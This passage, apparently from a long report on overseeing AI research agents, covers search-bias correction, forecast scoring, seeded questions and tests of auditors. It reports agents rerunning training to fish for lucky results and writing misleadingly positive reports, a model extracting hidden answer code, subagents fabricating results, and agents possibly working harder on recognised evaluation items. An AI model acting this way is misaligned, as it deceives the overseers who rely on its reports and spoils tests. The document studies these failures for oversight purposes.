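Xiao and colleagues (a different team from Xiao and Yu) try to measure and correct the bias from a one-sided search afterward, rather than prevent such a search. They want to estimate the average score of all the documents in a fixed evidence pool, on a scale from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). Simply averaging the scores of the documents the agent read would carry over any bias in its search.

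Suppose the pool has four documents, two fully for a claim and two fully against it, so the true average is 0. The agent opens one document. Because of the way the search engine ranks them, it picks each supporting document with a probability of 0.4 and each opposing one with a probability of 0.1. The average score of the document it reads is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The correction gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to choose. It divides each score by the number of documents in the pool times the probability of choosing that document. A supporting document now counts as 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625, and an opposing one as −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The average is

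0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 0

This is right on average, but any single run gives either 0.625 or −2.5, and −2.5 is not even on the scale. To reduce these swings, Xiao and colleagues first have a statistical model predict the score of every document in the pool. They then correct only the errors in those predictions. For a search of up to K rounds, the estimate is

average prediction + (1/K) × sum of (score − prediction) / (N × p × s)

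The sum runs over the documents the agent read. N is the number of documents in the pool, p is the probability that the agent would choose that document, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. In the example, predictions of +0.5 and −0.5 would change the two possible estimates to about 0.31 and −1.25.

Xiao and colleagues then keep only part of the correction, about half in their main tests, and cut off values outside the scale. This removes the guarantee of being right on average but makes errors smaller in a typical run.

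### Documents the agent could never reach

No weighting can correct for a document that the agent had no chance of opening. In that case the method gives a range. Suppose the agent could never reach 20% of the pool, and the other 80% has an average score of 0.5. If every unreachable document is fully against the claim, the true average is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2

If every one is fully in favor, it is

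0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

The true average therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the evidence favors the claim even if every missing document counts against it. That would no longer be certain if more than a third of the pool were missing, because the lower bound falls to zero at one third ((2/3) × 0.5 − 1/3 = 0).

In one simulation, the agent always chose the same documents, which left an average of 3.6% of the pool reachable. The range contained the true value in all 16,000 cases. But because so little of the pool was reachable, the range averaged about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide, so an overseer can learn almost nothing from it.

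### Tests on medical reviews and a public agent

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with about 16 candidate studies each. Two language models searched for four rounds. The researchers also tested Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debate topics, and measured the estimates after it had read two documents. In both tests, they put supporting evidence first in some runs and opposing evidence first in others.

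In the table, error is the average distance from the true pool average, and order sensitivity is how much the estimate changes when the order is reversed.

| Estimate | Medical: error | Medical: order sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
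| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Partial correction | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Partial correction had the smallest error in both tests. Compared with averaging the documents read, it reduced the error by 9% on the medical questions and by 60% for the public agent. It reduced order sensitivity by 39% and 87%, respectively.

Little of the 60% reduction in error came from the correction. For the public agent, predictions made without using anything the agent had read reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.240 on their own, which is 97% of the whole improvement. On the medical questions, however, the predictions alone did worst, and combining them with what the agent had read helped.

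A third test used the same kind of debate topics and allowed up to ten rounds of searching. In it, a much simpler method had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for the partial correction, though its answers depended more on the order of the documents. This method took the average of the documents read and moved it three quarters of the way toward the average verdict on earlier questions. The partial correction also got the overall direction wrong in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the plain average of the documents read.

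Any estimate that responds less to the documents will also be less sensitive to their order, so Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with simple alternatives at the same level of error. Their method was less order-sensitive in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. At the same level of order sensitivity, it had a smaller error in 3 comparisons and a larger one in 10. The main reason to use the weighting is therefore that it protects against the order of search results, and its advantage in accuracy is less certain.

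### Correcting the search cannot also measure its effect

Xiao and colleagues prove that an overseer cannot use the corrected estimates to find out whether a new search engine has changed what an agent reads. In the pool of four documents, reversing the ranking would change the average score of the document read from 0.6 to −0.6, a real effect of 1.2. But the corrected estimate averages 0 under both rankings, so the difference between the corrected estimates also averages 0.

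The proof generalizes the same subtraction. If an estimate equals the pool average under every way of searching, then any two ways of searching must give the same estimate on average, even if the agent read very different documents. A good correction therefore removes the effect that the overseer wants to measure.

To measure the effect of an agent's search decisions, the overseer has to change the search and run it again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs on medical questions, comparing the agent's choice of documents with random choice, and its decision about when to stop with a fixed ten rounds. The effect of the agent's document choices was fairly consistent when they repeated the experiment, with a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effect of its stopping decisions was mostly noise, with a reliability of about 0.10. Differences between corrected estimates were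 a poor guide to the effect of document choices, with rank correlations of 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other.

### What an overseer needs, and what the open web provides

SmoothScore needs the full text of every cited document but no access to the agent that wrote the report, so it can be used on commercial products that hide their searches. The full texts can be hard to get, though. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the pages their systems cited, because of paywalls and dead links. If each page independently has an 85% chance of being available, an overseer will get every source for a 20-source report only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). A missing paper may contain an important qualification, so the overseer should record which conclusions depend on texts that nobody could check.

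The correction by Xiao and colleagues requires much more information, since it uses the complete pool of documents and the agent's probability of choosing each one. Listing the pool raises the same problem as the unknown number of trials in the disclosure games, and commercial search engines and agents do not normally supply the probabilities. In the ten-round test, even the decision to stop needed an artificial rule, with the software turning the model's advice into a probability of 0.75 or 0.10. The web has no fixed list of documents, and an agent that always opens the top results has no chance of reaching most of them.

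The method is more realistic for closed collections, such as a company's files or the studies a review team has already screened. But an overseer with the complete list may have a simpler option. If the pool holds only 16 studies, a second synthesizer can read all of them. If it holds thousands, the overseer can draw 25 at random and score them without knowing how the agent searched. Scores between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the average of 25 has a standard error of at most 1/√25, or 0.2. If the random documents average −0.1 and the ones the agent read average 0.6, the agent almost certainly read a one-sided selection.

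On the open web, the overseer can approximate a pool by running several searches from different starting points, including one for the opposite conclusion, and merging the results. The pool will still lack any documents that all the searches missed, and the overseer cannot calculate a range for them without guessing how many there are. The average also gives large and small trials the same weight and counts copies of one study separately. Xiao and colleagues allow other weights, but the overseer has to choose them before seeing which conclusion they support.

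## Scoring conclusions against outcomes

An overseer who cannot follow the synthesizer's reasoning can wait to see whether the conclusions come true. This takes a long record of conclusions and a way to score them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A synthesizer is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The *Brier score* is a broader measure of accuracy. For each forecast, the overseer squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The score is the average of these squares. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

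Take a set of questions where 70% of the events happen. Always saying 90% scores

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

and always saying 70% scores

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

The overconfidence adds 0.04 to the score. Always saying 70% is perfectly calibrated but still not very useful, because it doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. If another synthesizer says 90% for half of the events and 50% for the other half, and is right about both rates, it scores 0.17. Forecasting researchers call this ability to tell events apart *discrimination*.

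Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some sets are harder than others. The research agency of the US intelligence community avoided this problem between 2011 and 2015 by holding forecasting competitions. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that five university groups competed to predict the same hundreds of events, and the group with the best Brier score won.

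A record must also be fairly long to expose a fault in reasoning. In the earlier example of the informant who spoke to three officers, double counting turned a correct 67% into 89%. On questions like that one, double counting would worsen the score by about 0.05 on average, but the difference on any single question varies much more than that by chance. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 72 independent questions.

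### Six years of Canadian forecasts

Most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). The unit covering the Middle East and Africa in the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat did track accuracy. From 2005 to 2011, its 15 analysts gave their forecasts probabilities, using nine values from 0/10 to 10/10. These appeared in internal copies of their reports but not in the finished versions. One forecast, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

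*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) took every judgment in a set of intelligence reports, removed those that could not be scored, and scored the remaining forecasts.

| Judgments remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
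| Forecasts by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. Each coded a different set of forecasts, but both coded the same 50 as a test and agreed on 90% of them.

The 1,514 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

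The analysts erred mostly by being underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend each forecast to managers and skeptical officials.

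An overseer with such a record can use it to correct later conclusions. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast to a more extreme point on the analysts' own scale, so that 7.5 out of 10 became 9, and 2.5 became 1. This cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. It also turned 9 out of 10 into certainty, which few overseers would want to publish.

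Analysts choose what to forecast, so a good score could mean that they chose easy questions. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and could score the 2,013 that used standard terms such as "likely". These were also accurate and underconfident. Easy topics did not seem to be the main explanation, partly because forecasts presented as key judgments in the reports were as good as forecasts in general.

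Later work on a much larger group found the opposite bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

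Review may explain part of the difference. A Canadian forecast went through the analyst's manager and often other experts before it appeared in a report, while Friedman tested individual officials. But the people and questions also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much review helps. Borrowing a correction from another organization is risky, because pushing overconfident officials' forecasts toward 0 and 100% would make them worse.

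Scientists' judgments about research can be scored in the same way. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports 773 forecasts about attempts to repeat five laboratory studies. None of the attempts succeeded, and the average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. With only five studies, all with the same outcome, the score mainly measures the forecasters' optimism, since a pessimist who could not tell good research from bad would have scored very well.

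### AI research checked against an answer the agents lacked

Overseers of AI agents can get an outcome sooner by assigning a question that people have already answered in work the agents have not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

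Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. The part of the method that the task allowed achieved only 15% of that gain when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote reports implying success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own reruns at all. Both reports also barely acknowledged the existing methods that the models had built on.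 According to Owen and Bye, the reports left out that the techniques were unhelpful, already known, or both, though they were not directly untrue. The comparison with SDPO showed that the results were weak, but Epoch AI needed the transcripts to learn how the models had inflated them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human experts instead of a numerical target to score an agent's research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is facing data unlike the data it was given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to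 answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

Reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to their computing setup and hundreds of experiments. The faults were in their choice of experiments and their conclusions. In the data paper, the agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap."

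The agents handled evidence better. A review of the logs found no case where they hid or misrepresented data to support a stronger conclusion. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator, which had been instructed to check their work, caught all five. In both papers, the conclusion was bad even though the inputs were faithful.

A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It pointed out that six failed signals could not establish the data paper's conclusion. The agents mostly responded to criticism from other AI systems by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing their approach.

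This test's scoring is less objective than Epoch AI's. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favored their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found no answer. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw many of the same failings.

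All of these models now have successors. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but again fell short in judgment, this time in designing informative experiments and interpreting results. The models had a single attempt at each task, so this evidence is limited.

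### Conclusions that escape scoring

In the Canadian reports, 61% of the judgments were excluded before scoring. A quarter of all the judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. A synthesizer often has to write such conclusions, and later events may never confirm or refute them. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, which an overseer can score only if the condition is met.

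Other outcomes become known too late. Searchers could test the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons only after the invasion. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had called breakthroughs 10 to 15 years earlier, and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. That result came too late to help anyone who had invested on the magazine's advice. A successful warning can also look wrong afterward, because a government that acts on it may prevent the event.

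Vague wording also protects a synthesizer from a bad score. About 16% of the Canadian forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to convert into numbers. Roughly 20% of those with numbers described the event too loosely for the coders to tell whether it had happened. When Mandel and Barnes counted each "could" or "might" as 50%, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097. An overseer who announces this rule in advance gives synthesizers a reason to state a probability whenever they can do better than a 50% guess.

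When reports don't state probabilities, asking readers to supply them works less well. One US study compared intelligence reports with a prediction market by having readers estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own forecasts. The study may therefore have partly measured the accuracy of the readers rather than that of the reports.

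A good average can hide a rare, grave error. A synthesizer who gives 95% to each of 100 events, of which 99 happen, has a Brier score of

(99 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 100 ≈ 0.01

That is far better than the Canadian record, but the score would be the same whether the one miss concerned a minor election or a war. The overseer can give important forecasts more weight if someone sets the weights before the outcomes are known. But grave events are rare, so even a weighted record will contain few of them.

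### Seeding a pipeline with known answers

An overseer who already knows the answers to some questions can score conclusions without waiting for outcomes. In this method, called *seeding*, the overseer mixes those questions into the ordinary work without telling the gatherers or the synthesizer which ones they are. If the gathered items pass their input checks but the conclusion is wrong, the gatherers probably left something out or the synthesizer weighed the items badly. Seeded questions can also show whether two synthesizers tend to make the same mistakes.

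Seeding takes many questions to rule out even fairly common errors. If a synthesizer gets all 20 questions right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With all 100 right, it could still be as high as 3%. With the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, 100 seeds could cost $300,000 in model use alone, and experts would have to read every paper.

The overseer must also keep the answers from the models being tested. While Epoch AI was finishing its study, companies released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and its transcript shows that it searched the supplied code for that name. The question had become a test of whether a model could carry out a known idea, though no model matched the original result. An agent may also find a stored answer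 during the test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code containing the expected answer to one of its tasks. For questions about past events, the overseer has to remove every document written after the outcome, or the gatherers will find the outcome there.

Seeds also stop being representative if an agent recognizes them and works more carefully on them. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think it is becoming infeasible to hide one from capable models. An overseer can check for this problem by comparing trace logs. If an agent searches longer or checks more sources on the seeds than on ordinary questions, its score on the seeds will probably be too high.

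The choice of questions can mislead even when the agent suspects nothing. Seed questions have known answers, so a set of them will tend to leave out disputes in which the evidence stays mixed. The overseer can add some questions whose right answer is that nobody can tell yet. The set also needs both true and false claims. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rightly rejected both agents' papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

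## Tests of how well auditors catch faulty conclusions

Over many cases, outcome records and seeded questions show how well a synthesizer reasons. An overseer who must soon decide whether to approve a single report needs an auditor, human or AI, to read it and judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence. Researchers have begun to test such auditors, mostly by giving them work whose faults the researchers already know.

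### Nine standards for an intelligence report

After the failed estimate on Iraq, the US Congress made this kind of audit a legal duty. Section 1019 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and produced with proper analytic methods. ODNI turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015 with the version containing the probability terms used earlier.

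Four of the directive's five standards repeat the law's requirements for objectivity, independence, timeliness and full use of sources. The fifth consists of nine "tradecraft" standards for reasoning and presentation.

| Tradecraft standard | Can a rater judge it from the report alone? |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | Only whether a description is there |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Yes, except whether the stated probability is right |
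| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Mostly |
| Analyze alternative explanations | Only the alternatives that the report mentions, or that the rater thinks of |
| Show relevance and address implications | Yes |
| Argue clearly and acknowledge contrary information | Yes for the logic, no for information left out |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Only with the earlier reports |
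| Make accurate judgments | No |
| Use effective visual information | Yes |

Every agency must regularly grade its own reports against these standards and send ODNI an annual account. ODNI also runs reviews across all the agencies, and its ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure.

Under the standard on accuracy, analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can with the information available, state them precisely enough for someone to check later, and not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong. On the official rating scale, raters score this standard by whether the judgments are unclear, conditional or unconditional, so a clear but mistaken judgment can get full marks. Like the appraisal tools for systematic reviews, the scale mostly covers what authors wrote about their evidence, and a rater who has only the report cannot tell whether they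 used all of it.

### How often raters agree

In an experiment published in 2019, researchers from the University of Melbourne and other institutions tested whether people who apply these standards reach the same verdict. Fifteen raters each graded 64 reports on four fictional intelligence problems. They used the official rating scale, leaving out the standard on changes from earlier judgments. They first trained together for two hours and settled their differences over sample reports, then graded alone for four days.

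The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports and 0 if none does. For a single rater it was 0.366, which statisticians usually call poor.

Averaging several raters helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater has a reliability of r, the standard formula for the average of k raters is

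k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters this gives

(3 × 0.366) / (1 + 2 × 0.366) ≈ 0.63

The researchers measured 0.608 for groups of three, 0.768 for groups of six and 0.897 for all fifteen. They advised using at least three raters for each report.

Better criteria can raise reliability without adding raters. The raters agreed least about the standard on visual information, and dropping it raised the reliability of three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

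The raters were humanities graduates and doctoral students with experience of marking essays, not intelligence officers. The problems were easier to grade than real ones, because each came with all the information needed to solve it. Professional raters might be more consistent, or they might disagree more over real cases with missing evidence.

Agreement among raters also doesn't show that their scores are accurate, and the researchers did not compare the scores with the correct answers to the problems. The raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. One described a report that got a high score for its clear message even though it did not address the question. Fifteen raters using the same scale may all give that report a high score, and adding more raters will not lower it.

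### One fault hidden in a long report

AI auditors cost much less than a panel of people, and developers already use them to choose between drafts and to train research agents. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 language models as auditors. They took traces and reports from research agents and had a language model insert one fault into each, such as a fabricated finding, a dropped search condition or a contradiction. Two people checked every pair of original and altered versions. Each tested model scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

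| Location of the fault | Pairs | Best judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning, all faults | 140 | gpt-oss-120b | 45.7% |
| Agent's reasoning, omitted or fabricated evidence | 71 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% |
| Agent's use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report, all faults | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |
| Final report, synthesis faults | 29 | gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% |

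50% is not the chance level for these success rates, so the rates below it are not necessarily worse than guessing. A judge got no credit when it gave both versions the same score, so one that gave every report 4 out of 5 would have had a success rate of zero. Qwen3-32B had a success rate of zero on the reasoning faults, probably because it almost always gave both versions the same score. The test therefore measures whether a single fault lowers the overall score a judge gives a report. Many judges might still recognize the fault if someone pointed to it.

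The higher figure for synthesis is only weak evidence that judges can catch faulty conclusions. It comes from just 29 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. The category also covers only incoherence, meaning contradictions, gaps in the reasoning and poor organization, and a coherent report can still weigh its evidence badly. The closest match to that problem is the second row of the table, which includes cases where the agent had collected relevant evidence and did not use it. The best judge succeeded 38% of the time in that row.

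Judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole document. On faults in the final report, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. An overseer can therefore have the auditor score a report passage by passage. But judges were better at noticing that a report had drifted off its topic when they saw all of it, and they would probably also need to see all of it to catch a conclusion that ignores evidence presented ten pages earlier.

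Judges were even less accurate when they had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven faulty versions, and the drop was largest for traces. A developer who generates many reports and keeps the highest-scoring one relies on this weaker ability to choose among several drafts.

### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs

An auditor may miss a fault because the document contains no sign of it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults:

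- testing a method on easy datasets that make it look good
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting only the measures that favor the method
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result

The last of these is a fault of synthesis, and both systems were prone to it. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal scoring function five versions of a project and reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the version with the worst training results and the best test score in 49% of trials, though it had never chosen that version before the reversal. A paper about the chosen version can omit the other four without containing a false sentence.

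Luo and colleagues then built a set of 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. They planted faults that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, such as leakage and misused measures. The auditor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the trace logs and code as well.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
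|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Best result selected afterward | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. With the logs and code, it was clearly useful but still raised many false alarms. False alarms matter more when faults are less common than in the test. If one project in ten were faulty, an auditor with the same overall detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those would have the fault.

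The test was also easier than ordinary auditing in two ways. The auditor's instructions named the fault to look for and gave rules for detecting it. Luo and colleagues also edited the logs to match each leak they planted, so the logs always contained evidence of it, whereas a real system may not log all its work.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper an AI system has written. Human auditors, such as the statisticians who saw only one of each AI agent's 100 analyses, also need the logs and code.

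### Reports that ignore their own failed tests

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents let a result change what they do next. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where written standards specify which analyses are valid. For example, before an engineer compares two machines, a test has to show that the measuring gauge gives repeatable readings. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the measured variation, the comparison may reflect only noise, and the engineer should stop or fix the gauge. The benchmark includes matching versions of each such decision, some in which the test passes and others in which it fails.

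Thirteen models attempted the tasks. The agents took the right route in 92% of the matched decisions where the test passed and in 19% of those where it failed. In one group of tasks, the manufacturing process was unstable, so the agents should have switched to another analysis. In 216 of 234 first attempts, they instead calculated the measure of process performance that the instability had ruled out.

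Many of these agents had the right information. In 174 cases, the trace recorded a correct failing test before the analysis that the test ruled out. The agent may not have read the test result before running the analysis, though, because one script can calculate both.

These figures come from a program that reads the trace and counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent never used the result. To find out what the reports concluded, Peng and colleagues had certified quality-control experts read 60 cases from 11 of the agents without knowing which model had written them. Three experts judged each case. They estimated that the reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (95% interval 31% to 61%).

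The experts and the program often disagreed. In 17 of 32 cases that the program marked as failures to stop, the report stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended a forbidden action. In the other 15, the report withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. The program also missed errors in six of 20 cases where the agent was right to continue. In those six, the agent followed the correct route, but its report claimed more than the evidence supported. Auditing the trace and auditing the conclusion catch different faults, so an overseer with the resources for both should not substitute one for the other.

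One report shows how a warning can disappear. The agent calculated a performance score of 0.60 and warned that the process was too unstable for the score to describe it as a whole. Later, the project summary gave the same 0.60 as a finding about long-term performance, without the warning. A reader checking the number against the calculation would find a perfect match. To catch the change, an auditor has to compare each claim in the summary with the limits stated where the result first appears. (This example comes from a follow-up pass that relied on an AI model's labels, with no new expert review.)

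The written standards made the experts' task easier than most audits of conclusions. In 44 of the 60 cases, all three experts agreed on whether the report stated a forbidden conclusion (kappa 0.72). Few fields have rules this explicit, and even in this field people do not always follow them. Of 63 human gauge studies in a private collection, only 16 applied one of the criteria that the benchmark enforces, so the agents may partly have learned ordinary practice.

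Peng and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors by telling agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra then made the right choice in 79% of the decisions where a test had failed, up from 23%, but its accuracy where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve with this instruction. In a smaller experiment, it did better when the instructions stated the stopping rules, and its accuracy where it should have continued barely fell. For some agents, an overseer can therefore reduce these errors by writing the stopping rules into the plan, provided the overseer also checks that the agent still finishes sound work.

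### AI auditors against the experts

Three language models read the same 60 cases and answered the same questions as the experts. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, is newer than any judge in *Time to REFLECT*. In 40 of the cases, the agent should have stopped or changed course. The experts had found that the agent acted on invalid evidence in 18 of those reports but not in the other 22.

| Auditor | Caught, of 18 invalid reports | False alarms, of 22 others | Agreement with experts on all 60 cases |
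|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 11 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 6 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 5 | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra caught every invalid report but also marked half of the acceptable ones as invalid, usually because it counted a result as used when the agent had calculated it and then withheld it. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the invalid reports. An overseer using these models to estimate how often agents go wrong would get figures from 30% to 72%, while the experts' figure for the same cases was 45%. (The experts' 47% is the same finding weighted by how common each kind of decision was.) The percentages from the judge that scored overstated claims were unreliable in the same way.

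The models are more useful for deciding which reports people should read. All three gave the same answer in 34 of the 60 cases, and in 88% of those they matched the experts. If an overseer accepted the unanimous verdicts and sent the rest to experts, the experts would read 26 cases instead of 60, but about four of the 34 accepted verdicts would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for routine reports, but people should read any report that could lead to a war or a drug approval, even when the models agree.

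### Errors that agree with one another

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) separates the auditing tasks that ordinary code can do from those that need a model. It uses a system called CrossAudit, in which code checks everything that fixed rules can cover and a language model also reads the material. This language model normally comes from a different company than the model that wrote the material.

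In the study of reported results, each of 74 items contained a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. Every number in the report had a reference to the line it came from. Dong made a faulty copy of each item. In 49 copies, the documents were inconsistent. For example, a number in the report differed from the one in the log. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

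The code, a very strict input check, caught all 49 inconsistent copies but none of the 25 consistent ones, in which nothing contradicted the error. The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the program. In one case, it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where all the documents gave 1,000. Two of these catches rested on wrong calculations, so 21 were sound.

The AI auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 items that were meant to be correct. Dong read each objection and found that eight were right, because those items contained small, unintended defects. Anyone who tests an auditor, including an overseer using their own seeded questions, should check its objections in the same way, or some of its correct objections will count as false alarms.

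A second study used 140 small data tables with planted faults and 140 clean ones. A program based on the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they found 112. The auditor was better than the program at noticing values that made no physical sense. But it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, although each table had only 120 rows. Duplicated rows count the same evidence more than once, as happens when one informant's story arrives three times. An auditor that reads through the evidence once may miss such repeats, so an overseer should have a program compare the items directly.

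The wording of the auditor's task also made a large difference. In a third study, the auditor read programs that were each meant to solve one step of a larger scientific problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve everything. When the description named the step, the auditor flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. An auditor of a research report can make the same mistake if it isn't told which question the report was supposed to answer.

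### Reading the same work eight times

An overseer can also ask the same auditor to look again. Dong measured the effect on general-purpose programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of these defects. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, and they flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught

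1 − 0.893⁸ ≈ 60%

The shortfall suggests that repeated readings tend to miss the same defects, just as copies of one synthesizer tend to make the same mistakes. Combining 20 readings by models from three families raised the catch rate to 48.2%, but also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

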